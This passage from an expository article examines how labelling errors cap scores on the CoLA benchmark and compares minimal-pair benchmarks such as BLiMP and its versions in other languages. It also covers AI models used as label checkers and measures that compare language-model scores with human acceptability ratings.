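Two models with the same accuracy can have different MCCs, depending on how many of their mistakes are good sentences rejected and how many are bad sentences accepted. At 87 percent accuracy, the MCC can range from about 0.68 to 0.75. It would be 0.75 if all 26 mistakes in the example were good sentences that the model rejected. In the human test, the average student had an MCC of 0.697. For the majority vote, Warstadt and colleagues report 0.713 in their text, while Warstadt and Bowman report 0.761.

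Niu and Penn argue that MCC is a poor way to score a language model. The model produces a probability, so someone has to choose a cut-off before computing MCC, and a sentence just above the cut-off then counts the same as one far above it. They recommend the point-biserial correlation, which compares the binary labels directly with the model's continuous scores. This removes one arbitrary cut-off, but mistakes in the labels would lower this correlation too.

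### From wrong labels to a ceiling

Let $a$ be the share of sentences that a model judges correctly, and $e$ the share with a wrong label, meaning one that speakers who understood the sentence would reject. Assume that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels. The model then matches the label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens with probability $a(1-e)$, or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-a)e$. Two wrong answers always match because there are only two labels to choose from. So the expected accuracy is

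$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $e = 0.13$, a perfect model scores 87 percent. A model that judges 95 percent of the sentences correctly scores 83.3 percent, and one that judges 90 percent correctly scores 79.6 percent. The ten-point gap between the last model and the perfect one shrinks to 7.4 points, so wrong labels lower the scores of good models and also narrow the differences between them.

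The ceiling for MCC takes one more step. Let $q$ be the share of sentences with the label "acceptable" and $p$ the share that really are acceptable. If good and bad sentences are equally likely to have the wrong label, then $p = (q-e)/(1-2e)$, and a faultless model can expect

$$\text{MCC}_{\max} = (1-2e)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

With $q = 0.70$ and $e = 0.13$, $p$ is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.68. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates. The middle two rows use the two versions of the students' result, and the outer two use the ends of the margin of error.

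| Wrong labels | Highest expected accuracy | Highest expected MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 0.81 |
| 11% | 89% | 0.73 |
| 13% | 87% | 0.68 |
| 18% | 82% | 0.55 |

This range, estimated from 200 sentences, is so wide that a model with an MCC of 0.75 might be well above the ceiling or somewhat below it.

The students' majority also makes mistakes, which make the labels look worse than they are. If the majority was wrong about 3 percent of the sentences, independently of the labels, then only about 10.6 percent of the labels are wrong, and the ceiling for accuracy rises from 87 to 89 percent. On the other hand, linguistics students may have learned the authors' verdicts from the textbooks in CoLA, which would hide some wrong labels. This effect is probably small, because Juzek's online raters rejected a very similar share of his textbook labels.

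Graded ratings have a ceiling too. Average ratings with a reliability of $r$ owe a share $r$ of their variation to true acceptability and the rest to noise. A faultless model can't predict the noise, so its correlation with the averages would be

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\text{SD of true acceptability}}{\text{SD of average ratings}} = \sqrt{r}$$

If the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.81, as in the earlier Spearman–Brown example, the ceiling is 0.90. At a reliability of 0.95, close to what Langsford and colleagues found with about 18 Likert ratings per sentence, the ceiling is 0.97.

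The square root also means that a model can legitimately score higher than people. In the example with ten raters, a second group of ten would correlate with the first at only 0.81, because both averages contain noise. A perfect model adds no noise, so it would reach 0.90. An average student's score on CoLA is likewise a poor estimate of the ceiling, because the student's own mistakes lower it.

### Scores above the human one

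Most CoLA scores come from GLUE, a set of nine language tests that researchers used from 2018 to rank models on a public leaderboard. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured a human score for comparison. They recruited workers on an online platform and gave them short instructions and 20 practice sentences with answers. Five workers then judged each of 500 sentences from CoLA's test set. Their majority vote had an MCC of 0.664, compared with 0.654 for BigBird, the best model at the time, and 0.605 for BERT.

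Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative. It is about 0.05 below the PhD students' 0.713, and they attribute the gap to the students' expertise. That is plausible, but the gap could also be due to chance, since an MCC of this size has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 with 500 sentences and 0.11 with 200.

They also looked at the sentences on which all five workers gave the same answer:

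| | All sentences | Unanimous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | 0.664 | 0.836 |
| BERT | 0.605 | 0.692 |

Dropping the disputed sentences raised the human score much more than BERT's. Some of the human gain is automatic, because the selection removes sentences on which the human vote was unreliable. Even the unanimous workers reached only 0.836, because some labels in the test set contradict all five of them. Those labels are the most likely to be wrong, unless the sentences mislead everyone, as the one about the rat, the cat and the dog does.

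Models soon scored higher than the crowd. Warstadt and colleagues' best model of 2018 scored only 0.34 on sources it had seen in training and 0.28 on others. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the top of the GLUE leaderboard on January 1, 2022. All nine models it lists were above the human score, ranging from 0.715 to 0.755 for Baidu's ERNIE.

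Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, report that the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place on GLUE as a whole. They distrust such rankings for several reasons, some of which apply to CoLA. The crowd workers judged fewer than half of the 1,063 test sentences, while the models judged all of them. Given the margin of error, the crowd's true score could be as high as 0.74. The workers also had 20 practice sentences, while the models trained on 8,551. When Nangia and Bowman gave BERT only 1,000 training sentences, its score fell to 0.49, and with 500 to 0.37.

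Luck and selection can also raise models' scores, whereas human scores aren't picked as the best from many groups of raters. Warstadt and Bowman trained BERT on CoLA 20 times, changing only the random starting point. Five runs failed completely, with an MCC of 0. The other 15 averaged 0.582, and the best reached 0.622, so a team that publishes its best run gains about 0.04 over a typical successful one. CoLA scores in recent papers still involve this kind of selection. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports the best result from 40 combinations of training settings, measured on the same development sentences used to choose the combination.

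*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) notes that many researchers regard GLUE as saturated, but papers on small models still report CoLA scores. *NeoBERT* (2025) lists development scores of 0.680, 0.714 and 0.753 for three models of similar size. Because CoLA's ceiling is somewhere around 0.7, differences like these may have little to do with how well the models judge sentences.

A score of 0.755 is clearly above the crowd workers' 0.664, but much less clearly above the linguistics students' score. Their majority judgment scored either 0.713 or 0.761, on a different, smaller set of sentences. A model that scores "above human" on the GLUE leaderboard has scored higher than five online workers who had 20 practice sentences.

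### How a model can profit from wrong labels

The ceiling formula assumed that a model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, but training can make them related. Juzek's raters liked "John perfectly rolled the ball" despite its star, and CoLA labels a similar sentence, "Mary beautifully plays the violin", acceptable. Suppose one textbook always stars sentences with such an adverb before the verb. A model trained on half of that book can learn to reject these sentences and get credit for doing so when tested on the other half, even though nearly everyone accepts them. A person who has never seen the book would accept them and be marked wrong.

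Here is what that could do to the scores on 1,000 sentences with 130 wrong labels:

| | Right labels matched | Wrong labels matched | Score | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless judge | 870 | 0 | 87.0% | 100% |
| Model with unrelated mistakes | 783 | 13 | 79.6% | 90% |
| Model that has learned authors' habits | 830 | 60 | 89.0% | 90% |

The two models judge English equally well, but the one that has learned the habits scores more than nine points higher than the other and also outscores the faultless judge.

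A model can also score higher by learning an author's habits, without copying any particular mistake. In one of CoLA's sources, an article on comparatives, 59 percent of the sentences are good, compared with nearly 85 percent in one textbook. A model that can distinguish the two sources by style or vocabulary will do better if it leans toward "good" on doubtful sentences from the textbook.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that models learn the habits of individual writers in other datasets. They studied three sets of questions and inferences in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. Telling BERT who had written each example raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, though one of the three gains could be chance. In two of the sets, BERT could also recognize some of the most productive writers from the text alone.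 In one set, its accuracy fell by up to 23 points on writers it had never seen. CoLA also has few sources, some of them very large, but they are books and articles that often borrow examples from other linguists, so the habits of a single author may be less distinct.

### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

Warstadt and colleagues foresaw part of the problem and split CoLA so that a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar sources can be compared. All the training sentences come from 17 of the 23 sources. Half of the development and test sentences come from the same 17, and the other half come from the remaining six. GLUE merges the two halves into one score, which hides any difference in how a model scores on them.

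*Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for the two halves of the development set. The researchers trained some models on CoLA and asked others, without such training, whether each sentence was acceptable. They compared these with a trained version of BERT from *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022). The table shows some of the models' MCCs alongside those of the five students, who judged 100 sentences from each half.

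| Judge | Trained on CoLA? | Familiar sources | Unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | no | 0.644 | 0.738 |
| Majority of students | no | 0.695 | 0.815 |
| BERT | yes | 0.725 | 0.565 |
| Suzume-Llama-3-8B | yes | 0.733 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 0.708 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 0.738 | 0.669 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.711 | 0.654 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.666 | 0.682 |

All three trained models scored higher than the students' majority on familiar sources and far lower on unfamiliar ones, which is the pattern that learned habits would produce. BERT's score was 0.16 lower on the unfamiliar half. The unfamiliar sentences don't seem to be harder, since the students did slightly better on them, although with 100 sentences in each half that improvement could be chance.

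The drop has other possible causes, however. The sources differ in subject as well as in author. One of the six unfamiliar sources is an article about sluicing, as in "I saw someone, but I don't know who", and Warstadt and Bowman found that it skews the mix of constructions in the development set. A model may fail on such sentences because it saw few of them in training, even if it learned nothing about any author's habits. Warstadt and colleagues interpret the drop in their own models this way. They also divided the sources at random in five other ways. The score on unfamiliar sources was lower in four of the five divisions, by 0.05 to 0.16, and slightly higher in the fifth, so the difference depends a lot on how the publications are divided.

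Qwen2.5-72B was not trained specifically on CoLA, yet it has the highest score in the table on familiar sources, above the students' score. It may judge the sentences well, but its web training data may also have included CoLA's training and development labels, which have been online since 2018, and discussions of the same textbook examples. GPT-4o's score does not drop between the two groups of sources, which makes it the best evidence in the table that a model can match linguists' marks about equally well for authors from both groups.

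Far more capable models have appeared since these tests, but they can't raise the ceiling. A model can reach it by judging sentences more accurately, and can consistently exceed it only by matching wrong labels.

### How to catch a model copying labels

The most direct test would look at the wrong labels separately. Collecting 30 ratings for each of the 1,043 sentences in the public development set would take about 31,000 ratings, fewer than Juzek collected for his dataset. Researchers could then pick out the labels that a clear majority of speakers disagree with and count how often a trained model matches them. If a model is wrong about 10 percent of all sentences and its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels, it should match about 10 percent of the wrong labels. The model in the last row of the example with 1,000 sentences matches 60 of 130, or 46 percent.

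A high figure could also mean that the raters misread those sentences and that both the model and the linguist were right. Comparing the two halves of the development set can help to tell these cases apart. A model that has learned English grammar should agree with disputed labels whether or not their authors appear in its training data, while a model that has learned the authors' habits should agree mainly with the authors it trained on.

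Geva and colleagues' last experiment suggests a second test. They moved between 10 and 30 percent of one writer's examples from the test data into the training data, keeping the training data the same size. In two of their three datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had only needed exposure to that writer's examples, which hadn't been especially hard.

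The same experiment could be run on CoLA, because *The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) gives a code for the source of every sentence. The corpus includes sentences from several general syntax textbooks that cover much the same constructions, so a researcher could train a model on all but one of these books and test it on the one left out. The researcher would then add some sentences from that book to the training data, choosing only constructions that the test doesn't include. If the score rose, the model would have learned something about the author, since the added sentences could teach it little about the constructions in the test.

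## Do benchmarks of sentence pairs avoid the problem?

Models can pick up authors' habits from CoLA because they train on its labels. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests language models without training them on such labels. It consists of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, and each set tests one contrast in English grammar. As in other tests of this kind, a model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

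Pairs also remove the need for a cut-off, because only the ranking of the two sentences counts. Linguists and crowds agree on rankings more often than on labels. The comparison works only if the two sentences are otherwise alike, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that pairs need careful matching for length and word frequency.

To get BLiMP's 67,000 pairs, Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each set that fixes the order of the phrases in both sentences. A program then filled the templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, with tags that mark, for example, which verbs take an object. BLiMP's expert labels therefore rest on linguists' judgments of the templates, and nobody has judged most of the pairs. A linguist had usually judged the labelled sentence itself in CoLA.

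The program sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this is harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. That is true if they differ only in a verb ending, but some pairs differ in a word that changes the meaning. "James is pleasant to flee from" should be better than "James is apt to flee from", which lacks an object. Only half of the raters preferred the first sentence, perhaps because fleeing from someone is rarely pleasant.

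### Majority and individual agreement

Warstadt and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers the same task as the models. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set, 335 pairs in all. A majority preferred the intended sentence in 323 pairs (96.4 percent). Individual raters chose it in 88.6 percent of their judgments.

The majority figure estimates how many labels most speakers would agree with, and the individual figure estimates how well one person would do on the test. As in the students' check of CoLA, a majority vote mostly cancels out independent mistakes, but labels that most people reject lower both figures.

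On BLiMP, the 12 pairs whose labels lacked majority support can account for at most about 3.6 of the 11.4 points of individual disagreement. The other 8 points or so come from people who disagreed with a label the majority supported, whether because they were careless, spoke a different dialect or found the contrast hard to hear.

Whether a model counts as better than people depends on which figure we use. Warstadt and colleagues compared their models with the average rater's 88.6 percent, and the best model, GPT-2, scored 81.5 percent. A model that scored 92 percent would do better than the average rater but worse than the same raters' majority vote.

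Both figures describe only the sets that passed the check. Warstadt and colleagues kept a set if the majority backed at least four of its five pairs, and dropped the two sets that failed. Each dropped set had at most three supported pairs, so including them would have lowered majority agreement from 96.4 percent to between 93.6 and 95.4 percent. Individual agreement would probably have fallen by about a point. The published majority figure therefore overstates how often the linguists' templates worked, although dropping bad sets is a sensible way to build a benchmark.

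The rule also can't guarantee that a set that passes is good, because it checks only five of the set's 1,000 pairs. If most speakers would reject the label in 30 percent of a set's pairs, five pairs drawn at random would still pass the rule 53 percent of the time.

The table shows an example pair from five of the sets that passed, with scores for the whole set:

| Intended as acceptable | Intended as unacceptable | Individual raters | GPT-2 |
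|---|---|---|---|
| Whose hat should Tonya wear? | Whose should Tonya wear hat? | 99% | 82% |
| Amanda was respected by some waitresses. | Amanda was respected by some picture. | 98% | 77% |
| Julia wasn't fun to talk to. | Julia wasn't unlikely to talk to. | 75% | 72% |
| What could Alan discover he has run around? | What could Alan discover who has run around? | 73% | 77% |
| Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed. | Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain. | 61% | 35% |

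The last set tests whether speakers can ask about part of a subject, as the second Betsy question does. Its example is hard to understand in either version, and "have" should be "has" because the subject is the touring, not the women. The set could pass with only 61 percent individual agreement because a majority vote counts a narrow majority the same as a wide one. If each of 20 raters has a 61 percent chance of choosing the intended sentence, most of them will choose it in 78 percent of pairs.

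### Later benchmarks and their checks

Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) built *RuBLiMP* from real Russian sentences instead of templates. They took the sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and books, and wrote rules that introduce one error into each. Then they sampled 50 pairs from each of the 45 sets and asked 20 linguistics students whether each pair isolates the intended error and shows a contrast in grammaticality. In the sample, 94.35 percent of pairs did both.

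In a separate forced-choice test, the combined votes of 144 crowd workers matched the label more than 95 percent of the time in every set, which is even better than that figure suggests. The two checks detect different faults. If a rule accidentally puts two errors into a sentence, speakers will reject it more readily, so the pair will do well in a forced-choice test. Only someone looking for the intended error will notice that the pair doesn't isolate it. Taktasheva and colleagues examined the Russian part of CLAMS, an older benchmark made from translated templates. They judged that 20 percent of its pairs were implausible and another 15 percent didn't isolate the phenomenon.

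Neither check measures the size of a contrast, which is why two other teams collected ratings. For BLiMP-NL, a Dutch benchmark with 84 sets, native speakers rated sentences from 1 to 7, and nobody saw both sentences of a pair. For *TurBLiMP*, Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025) had 30 Turkish speakers rate 216 sentences each. They z-scored the ratings and compared the averages for acceptable and unacceptable sentences in each of 16 phenomena. The gap ranged from 1.00 for islands to 2.14 for sentences that leave the past-tense ending off the first of two joined verbs. Gaps were also small for passives (1.06) and nominalization (1.15), in which a suffix turns a verb into a noun. A model earns the same credit for a pair at either end of this range.

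Başar and colleagues had ratings for only six pairs per phenomenon, and 17 of their 30 raters were linguistics students. They started with ten handwritten pairs per phenomenon, expanded these to 100 using hand-checked word suggestions from a language model, and then expanded them to 1,000 automatically.

In BLiMP-RO, the Romanian benchmark by Popa and colleagues, a majority of speakers agreed with the label in 487 of the 488 handwritten items that pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. The researchers had left out 20 of the original 528 items, mostly because the items had a flaw, such as a second error, or no consistent answer. Even if a majority had disagreed with the labels of all 20, the labels would have held in 96 percent of the items.

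Individual agreement was also 96 percent, well above BLiMP's 88.6. This may be partly because the sentences were written by hand, but they were also short, with a median of six words, and the students who judged them earned a bonus in a language or linguistics course. Agreement also varied between groups of students. Ten pairs appeared in two experiments, and students chose the intended sentence 97.2 percent of the time in one and 93.0 percent in the other.

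QFrBLiMP, for Quebec French, also has judgments for every pair. Twelve native speakers chose the sentence they found "well written", and on average 86 percent chose the intended one. The phrase "well written" may have led some of them to apply rules they learned in school.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 67,000 | 20 people choose, 5 pairs per set | majority backs 96.4% of labels |
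| RuBLiMP | 45,000 | linguistics students inspect 50 pairs per set | 94.35% of pairs plausible |
| TurBLiMP | 16,000 | 30 people rate 6 pairs per phenomenon | gaps of 1.00 to 2.14 on the z-score scale |
| QFrBLiMP | 1,711 | 12 people choose, every pair | 86% individual agreement |
| BLiMP-RO, handwritten part | 493 | 50 to 56 people choose, every pair | majority backs 487 of 488 labels |

The percentages can't be used to rank the benchmarks because they measure different things. In the larger benchmarks, only a small share of the pairs were checked, and in some, none were. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages, generated by a fully automated process, and no native speakers checked them.

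### Can AI models check the labels?

Finding a dozen native speakers is difficult for many of those 101 languages, so it would be convenient to have an AI model check the labels instead. Tang and Qu tested this approach on BLiMP and QFrBLiMP, for which every judge's individual choices are public. They call a label unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Labels were unsupported for 19 of 348 BLiMP pairs (5.5 percent) and 112 of 1,693 QFrBLiMP pairs (6.6 percent).

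The BLiMP figure is higher than the 3.6 percent in the original check. The published file lists 70 sets instead of 67, so it probably includes the dropped ones. Tang and Qu also count ties as unsupported. They stress that an unsupported label may still be right for some speakers. In one French pair, the judges split evenly over whether "la majorité des amis de Pierre" (most of Pierre's friends) takes a singular or a plural verb, and both are probably in use.

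Three AI models checked the pairs: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. They chose the better sentence of each pair, and in a separate task rated every sentence from 1 to 5. Choosing the unintended sentence, or failing to rate the intended one higher, counted as flagging the label. For comparison, Tang and Qu drew panels of one, three and five human judges, and scored people and AI models alike against the majority of the remaining judges. These are the results for BLiMP:

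| Checker | Agrees with the majority | Unsupported labels caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| AI models, choosing | 94–95% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| AI models, rating | 81–90% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

AI models that choose between sentences agree with the majority more often than five people do, but miss most of the bad labels. Their high agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a checker that approved every label without reading the sentences would agree with the majority on about 94.5 percent of these pairs and catch no bad labels. Rating the sentences instead of choosing between them catches more bad labels but also raises many false alarms.

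A larger human panel doesn't catch more unsupported labels either, probably because people are close to evenly split on many of them, but it flags fewer good ones. Tang and Qu combine the last two columns into one score. The best AI checker scored 0.254, one person 0.239 and three people 0.331. Telling the AI models which sentence should be acceptable and asking whether native speakers would agree made them, at best, about as good as one person.

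BLiMP has only 19 unsupported labels, so catching 9 to 20 percent of them means catching two to four. The gap between the best AI checker and three people could be due to chance, and Tang and Qu call the result a "weak pass" for their hypothesis. On QFrBLiMP, AI models that chose between sentences caught 38 to 46 percent of unsupported labels, not far below the 50 percent for one person. BLiMP's labels have been online for years, so the models may have learned some of them in training, which would explain why the models so rarely contradict them.

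### Losing the hard pairs

A checker that made mistakes at random would shrink a benchmark without changing models' scores much. Tang and Qu therefore looked at which good pairs an AI checker would throw out. They scored ten open language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on both benchmarks. Their main filter used Gemini's ratings, which had done best on BLiMP.

Among pairs that people support, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those the filter flagged than on the rest, with a margin of error of about three points. All ten models were less accurate on the flagged pairs with each of seven AI checkers (the three models in both tasks, plus a majority vote of the three). The 18.9-point gap mostly reflects Quebec French, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs. For BLiMP alone, the gap was 15.7 points, but the margin of error was 13 points.

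This filter can remove pairs on which models differ from speakers. In one French pair, 11 of the 12 judges preferred the sentence with the French word "copinages" to the one with the English loanword "plugs". Only two of the ten language models agreed with them, and six of the seven AI checkers flagged the pair.

Removing every pair the filter flagged raised the models' average score by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of random pairs. On QFrBLiMP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 87.9 to 94.4 percent. The filter deleted 426 pairs from that benchmark, but only 85 of them had unsupported labels, and it kept 27 other pairs whose labels were unsupported.

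Some of this rise would happen with any checker. Models also score 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single person flags, presumably because people and models both struggle with rare words and weak contrasts. Filtering by human judgment raises scores too. On QFrBLiMP, the AI filter raised scores by 3.4 points more than the human filter did, but on BLiMP, where it removed only 31 pairs, the two filters gave the same average. So there is strong evidence that AI filtering makes a benchmark easier than random removal does, but the evidence that it does so more than human filtering comes mainly from one dataset.

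Tang and Qu fixed the prompts, filter and criteria, then repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs from BLiMP-NL. Flagged pairs were again harder, by 13.4 points, and the filter raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. The average was again almost the same as after human filtering.

The order of the ten models barely changed under any filter, with at most two of the 45 pairs trading places. A researcher could therefore use an AI filter with little risk to find out which model is better, but not to find out how close models are to speakers.

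Tang and Qu suspect that AI checkers and language models make the same mistakes because both learn from similar text, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test models above 9 billion parameters, or checkers that reason before answering. They recommend sending flagged pairs for human review instead of deleting them.

Popa and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 5.5 write 6,000 further pairs for BLiMP-RO, which people then checked. The researchers kept the 5,942 on which two or three annotators fully agreed. Two large multilingual models, EuroLLM and Salamandra, scored 82 percent on the handwritten pairs and 90 to 91 percent on the new ones, while small models trained from scratch scored about the same on both. AI-written sentences may suit large models even when every label is right, though the new pairs may just be easier for models that know more Romanian.

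### What pairs fix and what they leave

On these figures, a model that always agreed with most speakers would score about 95 percent accuracy on BLiMP and 87 to 89 percent on CoLA. Much of the difference probably arises because comparing two sentences doesn't require a common scale or a cut-off. Sentence pairs still have a few problems.

Warstadt and colleagues based BLiMP on mainstream American and British English, and they warn that it could penalize a model for accepting "Suzy don't lie", which is acceptable in some dialects. Several of its sets also use first names to indicate gender, so a model must reject "Mary hugged himself".

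Weak contrasts also remain in these benchmarks and count as much as clear ones. A model with a perfect score on the set about touring Spain would prefer the intended sentences far more consistently than speakers do, but this would be little evidence that it judges English better. Popa and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting how often a model makes the same choice as a participant. Two participants made the same choice 93.1 percent of the time, and the best Romanian model's choice matched a participant's 89.8 percent of the time.

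Errors in templates are harder to spot, because generating more pairs only repeats them. Having people rate the pairs won't expose all of these errors. Basar and Bisazza (2026) found that an uneven distribution of morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, may significantly affect models' scores on Turkish pairs. Speakers could choose the right sentence in every pair without revealing this imbalance.

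More human judgments would catch many of the other template errors, and they are cheap, at least in English. Warstadt and colleagues paid 25 cents for five judgments. At that rate, having 20 people judge 30 pairs from each set, rather than five pairs, would cost about $2,000 before fees. If the majority still had to agree with the labels on at least 80 percent of the pairs, a set with 30 percent bad labels would pass 16 percent of the time instead of 53 percent.

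## Do language models fit graded ratings better than expert labels?

Unlike BLiMP's labels, graded ratings measure how much better one sentence sounds to people than another. They therefore allow a stricter test of whether a model's scores rise and fall with acceptability. Researchers must first convert the model's probabilities into estimates of acceptability for this test.

### From probability to acceptability

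Raw probability is a poor measure of acceptability because it also depends on a sentence's length and on how rare its words are. The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or **SLOR**, which Pauls and Klein introduced in 2012 for another task. Lau and colleagues found it the most successful of several formulas for predicting ratings:

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

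Here $\log P_m(S)$ is the log probability of the sentence under the model, $\log P_u(S)$ is the sum of the log frequencies of its words, and $|S|$ is the number of words. These invented values, in logarithms to base 10, show how it works:

| Sentence | Log probability | Summed log frequencies | Words | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barked. | −7 | −10 | 3 | 1.0 |
| The dog barked at the old man. | −12 | −19 | 7 | 1.0 |
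| The ocelot yowled. | −12 | −15 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Dog the barked. | −9.1 | −10 | 3 | 0.3 |

The raw probability of "Dog the barked" is about 800 times that of "The ocelot yowled". SLOR ranks "The ocelot yowled" higher because it corrects for how rare "ocelot" and "yowled" are. A SLOR of 1.0 means that a sentence's words are, on average, ten times as probable in context as their frequencies alone would suggest. The words in "Dog the barked" are, on average, only twice as probable.

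Lappin reviews how well such scores have predicted ratings. The best model in the original experiments, a recurrent neural network, had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings. In 2020, BERT and a similar model reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a formula that corrects only for length. In 2026, Jang and colleagues found correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 for newer models. All these tests included machine-translated sentences of widely varying quality, which makes high correlations easier to get.

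SLOR performed poorly with the models tested in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019), possibly because it always subtracts the full sum of the log frequencies. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) instead used human ratings to estimate how strongly each model's scores need correcting for length and frequency. Their method, MORCELA, predicted ratings significantly better than SLOR for the Pythia and OPT model families.

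The larger models in each family needed less correction, probably because they predict rare words better from context, so a rare word lowers the sentence's probability less. SLOR then overcorrects and gives sentences with rare words scores that are too high. MORCELA learns its corrections from ratings, which gives it an advantage in predicting ratings. A fair comparison with expert labels would also have to fit the corrections to those labels.

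### Matching the size of a contrast

*The Acceptability Delta Criterion* (Vázquez Martínez, 2021) proposes that a model should match the size of a contrast in human judgments as well as its direction. Its test set, LI-Adger, combines the 2013 journal sample with the sentences from Adger's textbook. It has more than 4,000 sentences in 2,365 pairs, with magnitude estimates from the original experiments.

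He z-scored the human ratings and each model's scores, then subtracted the bad sentence's score from the good one's. This gives a human contrast $\Delta_h$ and a model contrast $\Delta_m$ for every pair. A model passes if both contrasts have the same sign and

$$|\Delta_h - \Delta_m| < \delta$$

If the human contrast is 1.5 standard deviations and $\delta$ is 0.5, the model's contrast must be between 1.0 and 2.0. A model with a contrast of 0.3 would fail this criterion, although it would pass BLiMP's.

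These are the shares of pairs that some of the models passed:

| Model | Direction, by expert label | Direction, by human rating | Size within 1.0 | Size within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, as released | 87.1% | 86.8% | 66.1% | 37.6% |
| BERT, trained on CoLA | 93.6% | 92.5% | 56.1% | 30.7% |
| Trigram model, SLOR | 75.3% | 74.4% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
| Trigram model, raw probability | 67.1% | 66.8% | 32.9% | 16.5% |

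For the second column of percentages, Vázquez Martínez set $\delta$ to 5, which is so loose that little besides the direction of the difference counts. Replacing the linguists' labels with human ratings then lowered the scores by about one percentage point at most, since linguists and crowds rank most of these pairs the same way. The large drop comes from also requiring the difference to be the right size. The version of BERT that scored 94 percent fell to 31 percent. The article's abstract describes a fall from 94 to 38 percent, but those figures belong to different versions.

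Training BERT on CoLA's labels improved its agreement with linguists but worsened its match with the size of the contrasts in human judgments. Part of the decline may be an artefact of the scoring. Vázquez Martínez took the trained model's confidence in its chosen label and added a plus or minus sign. With two labels, that confidence can't be below 0.5, so even a middling sentence could not score between −0.5 and 0.5.

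The low scores are also hard to interpret because nobody measured how often a second group of raters would come within 0.5 of the first, though ratings are so reproducible that people would probably do much better than 38 percent. Vázquez Martínez corrected only the trigram model for length and frequency, which nearly doubled its score under the strictest criterion. A similar correction might have helped BERT.

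### Comparing two answer keys

Binary labels contain less information than a graded scale, which by itself lowers a model's correlation with them. It is therefore misleading to compare a model's correlation with ratings to its correlation with labels, even using Niu and Penn's point-biserial correlation for the labels.

Suppose acceptability follows a bell curve and a faultless judge labels the best 70 percent of sentences "good", about the same share as in CoLA. The correlation between true acceptability and those labels is then

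$$\frac{\phi(z)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{0.348}{0.458} = 0.76$$

where $q$ is the share of good sentences and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. A model that correlates at 0.80 with ratings would therefore be expected to correlate at only about 0.61 with the labels, even if the labels contained no mistakes.

A fairer test would convert the ratings into binary labels too, with the same share of acceptable sentences as the expert labels, and use the same measure for both sets. Juzek's dataset has both kinds of judgment, though his own test of BERT was inconclusive.

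### A dispute over eighty sentences

A model's score can depend more on how researchers question it than on which answer key they use. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 a task that linguists give to people. The task covered eight constructions, including centre embedding and adverb order, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked each model ten times whether each sentence was "grammatically correct in English".

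The models matched the theorists' labels 56 to 59 percent of the time. They answered "yes" to 74.7 percent of the questions, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They often changed their answers when asked again. Eighty people, ten for each construction, judged the same material. They were more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical sentences and more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

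Jennifer Hu (not the Hu who led the Chinese rating studies), Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the task also tests whether a model can interpret the term "grammatically correct". They wrote a matched partner for each sentence and checked which of the two the models gave the higher probability. On this measure, the models scored at or near 100 percent on every construction except centre embedding.

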